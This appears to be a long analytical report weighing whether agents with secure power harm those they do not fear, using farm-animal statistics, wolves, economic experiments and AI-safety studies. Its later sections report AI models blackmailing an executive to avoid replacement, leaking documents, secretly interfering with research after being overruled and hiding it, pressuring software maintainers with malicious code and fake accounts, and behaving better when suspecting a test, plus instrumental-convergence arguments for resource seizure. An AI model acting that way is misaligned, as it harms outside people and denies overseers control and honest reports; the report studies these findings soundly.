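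Mutual benefit protects the weaker party only while that party is hard to replace. As American farmers bought tractors, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Nobody hated or feared the animals, but their owners sold many of them for slaughter and stopped breeding new ones.

Brennan-Marquez considers that an AGI might "farm" people in case they became useful, and suggests that this need not be a catastrophe, since domestication has spared Bengal cats from having to look for food. But Bengal cats don't represent how people generally treat domestic animals, because chickens are much more typical.

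### Chickens, pigs and fish

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. That is about eleven for every person alive, and most were chickens. The total was under ten billion in 1961. In 2024 it rose by 1.85%, about twice as fast as the human population.

Fish are harder to count because governments record them by weight. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) divides the tonnage of each species by its typical weight at slaughter, and calculates that farms killed 124 billion fish in 2019, nine times as many as in 1990. Fishcount, the project behind this work, later estimated that farms killed 133 billion fish (range 86 to 181 billion) and about 630 billion crustaceans in 2022. Fishing fleets catch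 another 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish in an average year, according to *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024).

Nobody regularly measures how many farmed animals live in intensive systems. *Global farmed & factory farmed animals estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019) put the share at 74% of land animals and almost all farmed fish, but warned that the land figure relied on a source whose methods were unclear. The American data are better, and Our World in Data cites an estimate that 99% of US livestock were in intensive systems in 2022. *End of the Cage Age?* (Majewski, Potori and colleagues, 2024) reported that 44.9% of laying hens in the European Union were in cages in 2021. According to *Financing the transition to cage-free farming in the EU* (IEEP, 2026), between 86 and 95% of sows spend the weeks when they are suckling piglets in farrowing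 crates, where they cannot turn round.

Farmers use the crate because it saves space and labour and stops the sow from lying on her piglets. Few of them dislike pigs, and none sees pigs as a threat to their power. In the accounting at the beginning, G is a modest saving, C is close to zero, and w is too small for the harm H, which may be large, to outweigh the saving. Brennan-Marquez suspected that people worry so much about AGI because a sadistic one is terrifying to imagine, however unlikely. But putting billions of hens in cages did not require sadism.

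Greater human control over animals also made the harm worse. Farmers could not keep large flocks crowded indoors all year until they had vitamin D for the feed and drugs to control disease. After that, they could keep hens alive and laying without giving them sunlight or space.

### Two pence an egg

The European Union and the United Kingdom banned barren "battery" cages on commercial farms in 2012. The larger "enriched" cages that replaced them have perches and nesting areas, but a hen still has little chance to run, flap her wings or forage. In January 2026 the British environment department, Defra, proposed ending their use by 2032. Its assessment, *Ban the keeping of laying hens, pullets and breeder layers in cages* (2026), estimates that, at 2018 costs, an egg costs 1.1p (about 19%) more to produce in a barn than in a cage, and 2.1p (about 36%) more if the hens are free-range. *Financing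 the transition to cage‑free farming in the EU*, a summary of the IEEP study by Godfroy, Muro and colleagues, gives similar increases in running costs, of 22% and 34%. Two animal welfare groups commissioned that study, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the cost.

British supermarkets that still sold caged eggs in August 2025 charged 29p for a caged egg and 31p for a barn egg. A hen lays about 300 eggs a year, or one every 29 hours, so a shopper who knowingly chooses the caged egg values sparing a hen 29 hours in a cage at less than 2p. Barn hens are only somewhat better off, since a panel of experts scored their welfare at 44 out of 100, compared with 32 for caged hens and 51 for free-range hens. But the extra cost is also small. British households spend about 0.2% of their disposable income on eggs, so a 7% rise would cost a typical household £1.40 for every £10,000 of income.

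People say they would like to pay for better treatment of farmed animals. More than 80% of EU citizens think these animals should have better protection, according to IEEP. Yet in an American study reported by the trade publication WATTAgNet, 55% of consumers bought eggs mainly on price and did not distinguish caged from cage-free. These consumers may sincerely care about hens, but not enough to change what they buy.

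A defender of Herd's view can fairly object that shoppers are a poor model of a ruler. One shopper's choice barely affects any hen, and a farmer who spends more on hens than competitors do may go out of business. Many shoppers also cannot tell how the hens were kept when they buy foods made with eggs, such as biscuits. In Britain in 2024, caged hens laid 38% of the eggs that food processors used, compared with 24% of those sold in shops.

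People are kinder to animals when they vote than when they shop. In 2018, 63% of Californian voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, although shoppers there could already buy cage-free eggs. Fourteen American states had passed laws on the treatment of farm animals by early 2023, according to Food Safety News' *Challenges to growing animal welfare restrictions found ‘largely unsuccessful’* (2023). Agri-Pulse reported that the country's cage-free flock reached 146.4 million hens in March 2026, up 16% in a year. A ruler with secure power would be more like a voter than a shopper, because he could settle the matter for everyone and would have no competitors to undercut him.

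But even cheap reforms can take a long time. More than 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition against cages, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to phase them out. It planned to propose a law in 2023, but in its livestock strategy of July 2026 it was still planning to propose one, for hens, by the end of that year. Farmers would have to pay for the buildings in advance, and in Britain a conversion costs about £19 per hen. For sows, well-designed alternatives to the crate raise costs by only 2 to 4% once farmers have learned to use them, yet most sows are still in crates.

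Reform can also harm the animals. Martinic, Magrin and colleagues (2026), in *The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production*, note that cage-free farms may need more hens to produce the same number of eggs, so more hens could die in total.

Most people think a human matters far more than a hen, so a human ruler would probably not treat his subjects as people treat poultry. The comparison is closer for subjects he regarded as a lower kind of being, and for a superintelligence's treatment of people, though whether an AI would inherit even this much human kindness is a separate question. The egg figures still count against the idea that a little concern is enough whenever an agent can easily be kind, because the shoppers could easily afford the more expensive egg and many still bought the cheaper one.

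### Pets and charity

People are also capable of great kindness to animals that cannot harm them. Americans spent about $152 billion on their pets in 2024, according to the American Pet Products Association. American shelters killed an estimated 12 to 20 million dogs and cats a year in the 1970s and now kill around 600,000. Campaigners persuaded owners to neuter their pets and adopt from shelters, which is good evidence that a dominant group can become gentler without being forced to.

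People are kind mostly to the animals they favour. Charities for farmed animals spend a few hundred million dollars a year worldwide, less than half a cent for each land animal slaughtered. A pig can probably suffer about as much as a dog, but few people keep pigs as pets. cousin_it worried that a secure ruler would give generously to the creatures he liked and neglect everyone else, and pet owners who eat factory-farmed pork do something similar.

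### Wolves

Wolves support the fear argument much better than hens do. They killed livestock and occasionally attacked people, and European folklore portrayed them as terrifying. In the United States, settlers and then the federal government paid hunters to kill them, and by the middle of the twentieth century they had almost disappeared from the country outside Alaska.

People also tormented wolves. The naturalist John James Audubon watched a farmer climb into a pit where he had trapped three wolves, cut the tendons in their hind legs and set his dogs on them. The wolves hardly resisted. The farmer had lost livestock and wanted revenge, so the danger wolves posed explains why he hated them. But torturing them protected his animals no better than killing them would have.

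Attitudes toward wolves softened after the danger from them had fallen. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, and the government released 31 wolves in Yellowstone National Park in 1995 and 1996. In 2020 Colorado voters narrowly approved bringing wolves back to their state. Support came mainly from the cities, while most western counties, where the wolves were to live, voted against it. This fits the fear argument, since the people most willing to protect wolves were those whom wolves could not hurt. It also fits the explanation that people are more generous toward wolves when the livestock at risk belongs to someone else.

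European governments agreed in 1979 to protect wolves strictly, and by 2023 the EU had more than 20,000 of them. The European Commission found that wolves killed about 65,500 farm animals a year but had not killed a person in forty years. In 2025 the EU weakened their protection. People had come to tolerate wolves when they felt safe from them, but that tolerance shrank when wolves became a nuisance again, even though they were no serious danger to people.

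People treated wolves better as they came to fear them less, as the fear argument predicts. But this followed a campaign of extermination, much as Hobbes's frightened man stops conquering only when nobody is left to endanger him. People never feared hens, so there was no fear to fade, and they went on harming hens in much greater numbers than wolves.

### If meat needed no animals

Herd's supporters can reply that all this harm comes from wanting cheap meat and eggs. If people could make them without animals at no extra cost, G in the accounting would be zero, and even a shopper who cared very slightly about hens (any positive w) would leave them alone.

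Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks, is an attempt to make this possible. Singapore approved the first product in 2020 and the United States followed in 2023, but companies had sold only small quantities by the end of 2025. The chemical engineer David Humbird estimated in 2021 that even a large factory would spend about $37 to produce a kilogram of cells, several times the wholesale price of chicken. So nobody has yet been able to run the test properly.

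Italy banned the sale of cultivated meat in 2023, and seven American states had done so by the end of 2025, although the bans in Indiana and Texas were to last only two years. Supporters said they wanted to protect farmers, tradition and consumers' health, none of which requires hostility to cattle. The bans are weak evidence about what a ruler with secure power would do, because he would not need to satisfy a farm lobby, but he might share the feeling that real meat comes from an animal.

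Many consumers prefer farmed meat even when a substitute costs the same. In a study published in 2020, Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk asked Americans to choose between kinds of burger at the same price. Of those who chose one, 72% picked farmed beef and 5% picked cultivated meat. The choices were hypothetical and hardly anyone had tasted cultivated meat, so people may well change their minds once it is familiar. Still, to persuade buyers to switch, a substitute has to seem as good as farmed meat as well as match its price.

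Substitutes for animal products have a mixed record of reducing the number of animals killed. Kerosene began to replace whale oil in lamps in the 1850s, but whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales in the twentieth century. Manufacturers had found new uses for the oil in soap and margarine, and steamships and explosive harpoons had made whales cheaper to catch. Most countries stopped commercial whaling only in the 1980s, when there were few whales left to hunt and little money in it. Fur farming has declined more quickly. Fur farms killed about 140 million animals in 2014 and about 20 million in 2023, as fashion houses dropped fur and governments banned the farms, though warm coats without fur had been cheap for decades before that.

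Some harm would continue even with a perfect substitute for animal products, because the killing is part of what bullfighting crowds and trophy hunters want. But bullfighting and trophy hunting kill very few animals compared with farming. If cultivated meat became as cheap and as good as ordinary meat, and governments allowed it, far fewer animals would probably suffer on farms.

But most of those animals would not go on to live better lives, because farmers would stop breeding them, as they stopped breeding horses. Never existing may be no loss for a caged hen, but people who were no longer useful to a powerful agent could reasonably want a better outcome.

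## Experiments that separate threat from other motives, in people and in AI models

A caged hen is harmless to her owner, profitable to keep, and of little concern to most of the people who eat her eggs. Because these facts occur together, nobody can tell from the egg trade how much each one affects the way people treat her. Most historical cases have the same problem. Experimenters, however, can remove the threat and leave everything else unchanged. They have done this with people, in games for small sums of money, and with AI models, in simulated offices and computer networks.

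### The red button

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game that tests whether people attack out of fear alone. Two strangers sit at separate computers. Each has 1,500 yen, about $15 at the time, and a red button. If neither presses the button before time runs out, both keep their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer strike back.

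Nobody makes money by pressing the button, so two players who trust each other will both wait. A selfish player has a reason to press only if he thinks the other might. By the formula used earlier for Stalin's suspicions, the chance that the other will press must exceed roughly (C + wH)/L, where C is 100 yen, H and L are 1,000 yen each, and w is the weight he gives the stranger's losses relative to his own. A player who gives those losses no weight should press if he puts the chance above 10%. For one who weighs them a fifth as heavily as his own, the threshold is 30%.

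In another version, only one player has a button. That player has nothing to fear, so he will press it only if he is willing to pay the same 100 yen to make a stranger lose 1,000. Few people attacked in this version, but a large share did when both players had buttons. Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, concluded that the mere presence of a threat can lead people to pay for protection, even when they have no good reason to expect an attack.

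This is the best experimental evidence for the fear argument. The player with the only button is a small-scale version of an agent with secure power, and he usually leaves the other player alone. But the game sets G, the material gain from attacking, to zero, so it tests what people do when they have nothing to fear and nothing to gain, whereas Leopold's agents stood to gain rubber.

Later versions of the game divided players into groups. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) reports an experiment with 176 people in *minimal groups*, which experimenters form on a trivial basis, such as which of two painters people prefer. Players again attacked out of fear but not out of spite, and they attacked members of the other group no more often than members of their own.

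Nationality mattered more. *War or Peace?* describes a version for American, Chinese and Japanese players that added a blue button for a purely defensive strike. In each country, more than half of those who had pressed the red button switched to the blue one, so most had probably wanted protection. But they switched less often when facing a foreigner. Of 106 Chinese players, 15% stayed with the red button against a Japanese opponent, as did 24% of 99 Japanese players against a Chinese opponent. Fear alone cannot easily explain why these players turned down a purely defensive option.

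Greater strength did not make players gentler either. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) found that attacks were most common when three people faced one. The researchers had expected people to attack most often when they faced a group, because groups frighten people. They considered whether the imbalance itself might have created a sense of threat. The three could still lose money if the single player struck first, so they were stronger than their opponent but not secure, as were the invaders of the Chathams.

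Frightened people do not always attack, however. In the first of three experiments with a group version of the game, a potential threat made people feel intense fear, and also hope, but did not change how often they struck first (Song, 2023, *Preemptive Strikes or not*).

### Love of one's own group

Players with nothing to fear mostly left the other group alone, so belonging to different groups evidently does not make people enemies. The psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued in *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999) that attachment to one's own group does not require hostility to others, and that much discrimination happens because people reserve their help and trust for their own side. She thought this attachment can turn into hatred when groups compete for the same things, when one feels threatened by another, or when leaders exploit group differences to gain power.

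In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv tested whether people who make sacrifices for their own group also want to harm a rival group. Each player could keep some tokens, give them to a pool that helped the player's own group, or give them to a pool that helped the group just as much and also took money from the rival group. Players who gave tokens away overwhelmingly chose the pool that did not harm the rival group.

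Brewer's view fits Qatar, where the emir is generous to citizens and does much less for foreign workers without any sign of hating them. But the absence of hatred does little to protect excluded groups. In Halevy's game, players could help their own side with or without harming outsiders, and both options cost the same. If the harmful option had cost less, a player who loved his own group and was indifferent to outsiders would have chosen it.

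### Attacking for gain

In *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict* (2016), Carsten De Dreu and colleagues studied contests in which one side has something to gain and nothing to fear. Three attackers face three defenders, each with 20 units of money. Everyone decides privately how much to spend on the fight, and loses whatever they spend. If the attackers outspend the defenders, they take everything the defenders have left. Otherwise, everyone keeps what they did not spend. The defenders cannot take anything from the attackers, so an attacker who spends nothing is sure to keep all 20 units.

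Attackers still fought, even though they were in no danger. They spent less than defenders, coordinated less well and usually lost, and more attackers than defenders spent nothing. People in this game therefore worked harder to protect themselves than to rob others, which fits Hobbes's account of diffidence.

The defenders' strength limited what attackers could gain. Suppose the attackers know that the defenders will spend y of their 60 units. They can win by spending y + 1, and they take 60 − y, so the attack earns them

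(60 − y) − (y + 1) = 59 − 2y

This is positive until the defenders commit 30 units, half of what they have. If the defenders commit nothing, the attackers can spend a single unit and take 60. An agent with secure power always faces people whose y is effectively zero, because no amount they spend on defence can protect them.

### Paying to destroy

Some experiments have also removed the prospect of gain, to test whether people would still harm others. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald put 116 people into groups of four, had them place bets, and gave some of them an unearned bonus. Each player could then "burn" other players' money by paying between 2 and 25 per cent of the sum destroyed. Burning made nobody richer, yet 62.5 per cent of the players did it, and raising the price deterred fewer of them than one might expect.

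The richest players lost the most. Many of the players who burned others' money, especially those who had missed out on the bonus, seemed to care whether the others deserved what they had. A ruler should feel less of this resentment than his subjects, since nobody has more than he does. But players who had received the bonus also burned other people's money. They may have expected others to burn theirs and wanted revenge in advance, since all four players chose at the same time. They could not have been defending themselves, because burning someone's money did not stop that person from burning theirs.

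Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh dealt with revenge more directly in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009). Two players each received some money and chose how much of the other's to destroy. In the open version, each could see what the other had done, and players destroyed money in fewer than one in ten decisions. In the hidden version, chance also destroyed some of the money, so victims could not tell whether to blame their partner, and players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann found a smaller difference in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (2011), where players had to pay one unit to destroy five. About a tenth of players paid to destroy money openly, and about a quarter did so when it was hidden.

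Removing the fear of retaliation or blame made people more destructive in these games, whereas removing the fear of attack made them less destructive in the red-button game. The results are consistent because fear of attack counts toward S in the accounting and fear of the consequences counts toward C, and secure power lowers both.

Hidden destruction is still surprisingly common, given how rarely players with the only red button attack. The cost of doing harm cannot explain the gap, because each unit of harm cost twice as much in Abbink and Herrmann's game as in the red-button game. Concealment probably explains some of it, since the victim of a red button knows who pressed it. The set-up may explain more, because a player whose only move is to destroy someone's money may do it out of boredom or because he assumes the experimenter expects it.

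If concealment matters, it weakens Herd's argument that a ruler who wants people to like him will treat them well. That argument depends on people knowing whom to blame, and a ruler with an obedient superintelligence could keep them from knowing.

### Dictators with ten dollars

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one player some money and lets him decide how much, if any, to share with a stranger who can do nothing about it. This makes the game a simple laboratory model of secure power. Christoph Engel combined results from more than 600 versions in *Dictator Games* (2011). On average, dictators gave away about 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything.

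If people valued money as the logarithmic ruler does, an average gift of 28% would imply a weight w of about 0.39 (0.39/1.39 is 0.28), which is 39 times the weight that was enough to make everyone rich in the earlier example. Even if only a tiny part of this generosity carried over to a secure ruler, Herd's expectations would look reasonable for the people the ruler had in mind. However, a third of the dictators in the experiments gave nothing.

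John List's *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007) makes the average look less reassuring. List gave two strangers $5 each and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5 to keep or share. 71% of dictators gave something. When a different group of dictators could also take up to $5 from the other player, only 10% gave anything and more than 40% took the full amount. When both players had earned their money by working, about two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took.

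A dictator who takes everything may still care about the stranger. If he values each extra dollar equally, he will take all of the stranger's money even if he values the stranger's dollar at 90% of his own. But he would also have given nothing in the ordinary version, where most people gave something, so no fixed weight on the stranger's welfare fits both results. Many dictators seem to have avoided whichever choice looked most selfish, and keeping the whole bonus began to look decent when List added more selfish choices. A ruler with secure power can always regard himself as moderate, because he could take more. The version with earned money is more encouraging, because it suggests that people respect property even when its owner cannot defend it.

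### Power and feeling incompetent

A person can be safe from attack and still feel insecure. Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen's *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (2009) reports four studies of whether such insecurity makes powerful people aggressive. In one of them, people first recalled having or lacking power and feeling competent or incompetent, and then chose the volume of a noise used to punish a stranger's mistakes. Those who felt both powerful and incompetent were the most aggressive. Power did not make people who felt competent more aggressive, and the aggression disappeared when the researchers first boosted the participants' sense of their own worth.

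This resembles the fear argument but gives much less reason for hope about secure power. These people feared being bad at their jobs, and an army of loyal machines does not remove that fear. A ruler whose AI did everything better than he could might feel more inadequate than any manager, particularly if his critics kept calling him a buffoon. Herd could answer that such a ruler would have no job to be bad at. The ruler could also have all the reassurance he wanted, although it might come from the flattering AI that Herd hopes he would avoid.

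Research on power has a poor replication record, so results like Fast and Chen's should be treated with caution. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported, from a study of 42 people, that standing in an expansive "power pose" changed people's hormone levels and made them more willing to take risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people in 2015. Participants said they felt more powerful, but the study found no effect on hormones or risk-taking. Fast and Chen's studies did not depend on posture, and two of them measured the power people actually had at work. However, some of their participants only recalled a powerful moment for a few minutes, which is a weak substitute for having power.

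Later research has weakened the most famous demonstration that power makes people cruel. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo assigned young men to play guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University, and stopped after six days because the guards were abusing the prisoners. Thibault Le Texier later found in the archives that the staff had told the guards how to behave and pressed reluctant ones to be tougher. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam set up a similar prison for the BBC without such instructions, the guards were uneasy about using their power and the prisoners overthrew them.

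*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, provides clearer evidence that power corrupts. Leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers. Those with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense, although the followers posed no threat. The leaders had no opportunity to be cruel, so the experiment is evidence only of greed.

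### Small stakes and short sessions

The participants in these experiments had nothing close to absolute power. Most were students who controlled a few dollars for an hour, and an experimenter in the building could have stopped them at any time. The people most likely to gain secure power are heads of government who have fought for it over decades.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Andrew Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay found that players in dictator games gave away only a slightly smaller share when the sums were larger. The presence of an experimenter may affect giving more than the size of the stakes does. In 2013 Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer had a man who said he was in a hurry give casino chips to strangers at bus stops in Las Vegas while another person stood nearby. Those who did not know they were in an experiment kept all the chips, even when the man suggested that they could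 share them.

Short sessions also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a ruler has one chance in a thousand each day of giving a cruel order. An experiment that observed him for an hour would almost certainly record no cruel order, but he would have a 97% chance of giving at least one within ten years.

The games are therefore poor evidence of how often a secure ruler would be cruel, but better evidence of which motives exist. If a student pays to destroy a stranger's money when he has nothing to fear or gain, then some people do harm others without fearing them. The small stakes strengthen this conclusion, because the games offered little to anyone who wanted to hurt people badly.

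### Blackmail in a simulated office

Language models are convenient for experiments on threat because a researcher can put the same model through the same situation a hundred times and change one sentence. Here, "threat" means only that the model has information that someone will replace it or obstruct its goal, and the experiments cannot show whether it feels anything.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and co-authors at Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email for a fictional firm and was told to pursue a goal, such as serving American interests. It learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. In the main version, the firm's new direction also conflicted with the model's goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs,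 GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80% each, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The researchers then varied the planned replacement and the goal conflict separately. When the models faced neither, they behaved properly. When the firm planned to replace a model but shared its goal, many models still used blackmail, even if the replacement would pursue the same goal. When the goals conflicted but nobody planned to replace the model, many models leaked confidential documents to a competitor that shared their goals.

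Replacement alone was therefore enough to produce harm, as the fear argument predicts. A conflict of goals alone was also enough, but the fear argument predicts this only if "threat" covers every obstacle, as it would have to for the argument to explain T4.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) gives more weight to threat as a motive. It argues that a model that cared only about its goal would not mind being replaced by a model with the same goal, so the blackmail looks like a response to a danger to the model itself. In support, it cites a test in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real. In the original study, the model blackmailed 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was in a test. But the paper also cites an experiment in which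 two models behaved coercively with neither a conflict of goals nor an imminent threat, so threat cannot be the whole explanation.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and rarely covered situations where a model could act through software tools. They think that in such a situation the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction might. The models misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and less after training on stories about admirable AIs.

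If this is right, the threat worked partly as a cue. Many stories have a machine turn on people who plan to shut it down, and few have one turn on people for no reason. The experiment would then show what people expect threatened machines to do, and only indirectly what a machine with its own settled goals would do.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, examined how one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, weighs a goal against a harm. They had the model compare goals with other goals and harms with other harms, and gave each a score. They then made it choose between doing a harm and losing a goal. Adding the two scores explained more than half of the variation in choices held back for testing. The model tended more towards the harm when the goal was more important, and more towards refusal when the harm was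 more severe.

This has the same form as G − wH in the accounting. The result comes from a single, fairly small model, but it suggests that researchers can directly estimate something like w for an AI, which they have never managed to do for a king.

### What changed by 2026

Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on thousands of examples in which an AI declined to do harm in scenarios similar to those in their tests. The rate of harmful actions, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma, worked equally well. The tests were as threatening as before, so the drop came from a change in how the model responded to the threat.

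That result counts against the first premise of the fear argument, at least for AI. The threat that led one model to blackmail in nearly every run had little effect on its successors. A threat therefore leads to harm only when an agent gives too little weight to the person it could harm.

Small replications have found similar results. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with models from several companies and recorded no harmful action in 48 attempts, although some answers were cut off before the model had finished refusing. With so few attempts, the true average rate of harmful action could still be as high as 6%. But DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recent models, still blackmailed in more than 90% of runs.

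The improvement did not extend to every kind of misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory where the team planned to remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. The model under test had already objected, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of those. Most other models never interfered secretly, but many interfered openly, in anywhere from 2 of 20 runs (Claude Opus 4.7) to 13 of 20 (Claude Opus 4.6).

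Nobody threatened to switch these models off, though the experiment would have altered a model like them. Their stated reasons concerned the ethics of the research, which in this report's terms is closer to ideology than to fear, even if many people would sympathise with the objection. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adapted them to particular models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models interfere in ordinary work.

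They also describe a case outside the laboratory. An autonomous AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used piece of free software, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published an attack on him to make him reconsider. His only power over the agent was to reject its change.

### The maintainer who was no threat

In July 2026, a model attacked another software maintainer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI. The test asked models to find protected data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff had deliberately left the models with internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do.

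AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, a model went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

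The maintainer could not have switched Mythos 5 off and probably did not know it existed. The model did not need to dislike him either. It had a difficult task, his project looked like a means of completing it, and he stood in the way. AISI concluded that the model acted to finish the task and that deception was a by-product. This is harm for gain, without fear, and it resembles what happened to the Congolese villagers more than what happened to Stalin's officials.

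In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The model also had no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone, and it referred to the people it was deceiving as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If it had good reason to think they were, it showed no more indifference to people than someone who shoots characters in a video game. AISI needed to find out whether better information would have stopped it.

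### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by restarting the task from just before the attack. This time they simulated everything the model could reach, so it could harm nobody. A model on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers wrote into that summary, in up to 16 different ways, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet.

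After about four of the edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task instead of answering questions, it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. They then added a section to the summary that told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Facts about the victim had no measurable effect on the attack rate, while the direct prohibition in those last runs cut it from 100% to 12%. The researchers emphasize the three failures, but the model also seems to have given considerable weight to an instruction and almost none to the person. A powerful agent of this kind would be only as safe as its instructions, and if its power were secure, it would not answer to anyone who could instruct it.

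Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was not real. For example, it inferred that he was an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this *motivated reasoning* and think the likely motive was to complete the task, but acknowledge that their evidence for the motive is indirect.

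Talk of a "mercy death" gave the T4 doctors a similar excuse, by making the harm seem not to count. But excuses do not explain every attack. Across the models tested, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked. In the rest, it did not mention such harm at all, as one would expect if the models were indifferent.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Each gave a model a security challenge and a chance to attack an outsider who had nothing to do with the challenge.

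| Model | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver an attack on an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's figure is the hardest to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated. The low figures are also not equally reassuring, because the models gave different reasons for holding back. Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 in the runs where it held back. Those obstacles belong to C in the accounting, and a more capable model would overcome them more easily.

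The newer Claude models may also have behaved better because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment in only 2% of runs, and its successors raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from greater concern for outsiders and how much from greater suspicion of being tested. An agent that gained secure power could still care about outsiders, but if it had behaved well because someone might be watching, it would lose that reason once nobody could act on what they saw.

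## Whether a superintelligence would spare Earth a little sunlight

A superintelligence with secure power would not need to satisfy anyone watching it, so its treatment of people would depend on what it wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, expects it to kill everyone without hating anyone. In a 2008 essay, he wrote that such an AI would neither hate you nor love you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". If he is right, a secure AI would have no use for cruelty, as the fear argument holds, but people would still die.

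### Why almost any goal calls for more resources

Yudkowsky's claim does not depend on the AI having a particular goal. Whether its goal is to prove theorems, cure diseases or make paperclips, an AI can do more with more matter and energy, and can do nothing if someone switches it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this reasoning in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called it *instrumental convergence*, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones.

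Even an AI with a modest goal can have reason to acquire more resources. Suppose it wants only to have made exactly 1,000 paperclips. It has counted them and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it miscounted. Another set of sensors would halve that chance, but building them takes metal. The gain is tiny, but an AI that cares about nothing else has no reason not to take it. In the accounting used throughout this report, G is half a millionth and w is zero.

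*On Eating the Sun*, a forum essay, explains why an AI's search for resources would not stop at the Earth. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the maximum speed of a computer is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. An AI that valued computation might therefore want the Sun's material as well as its light.

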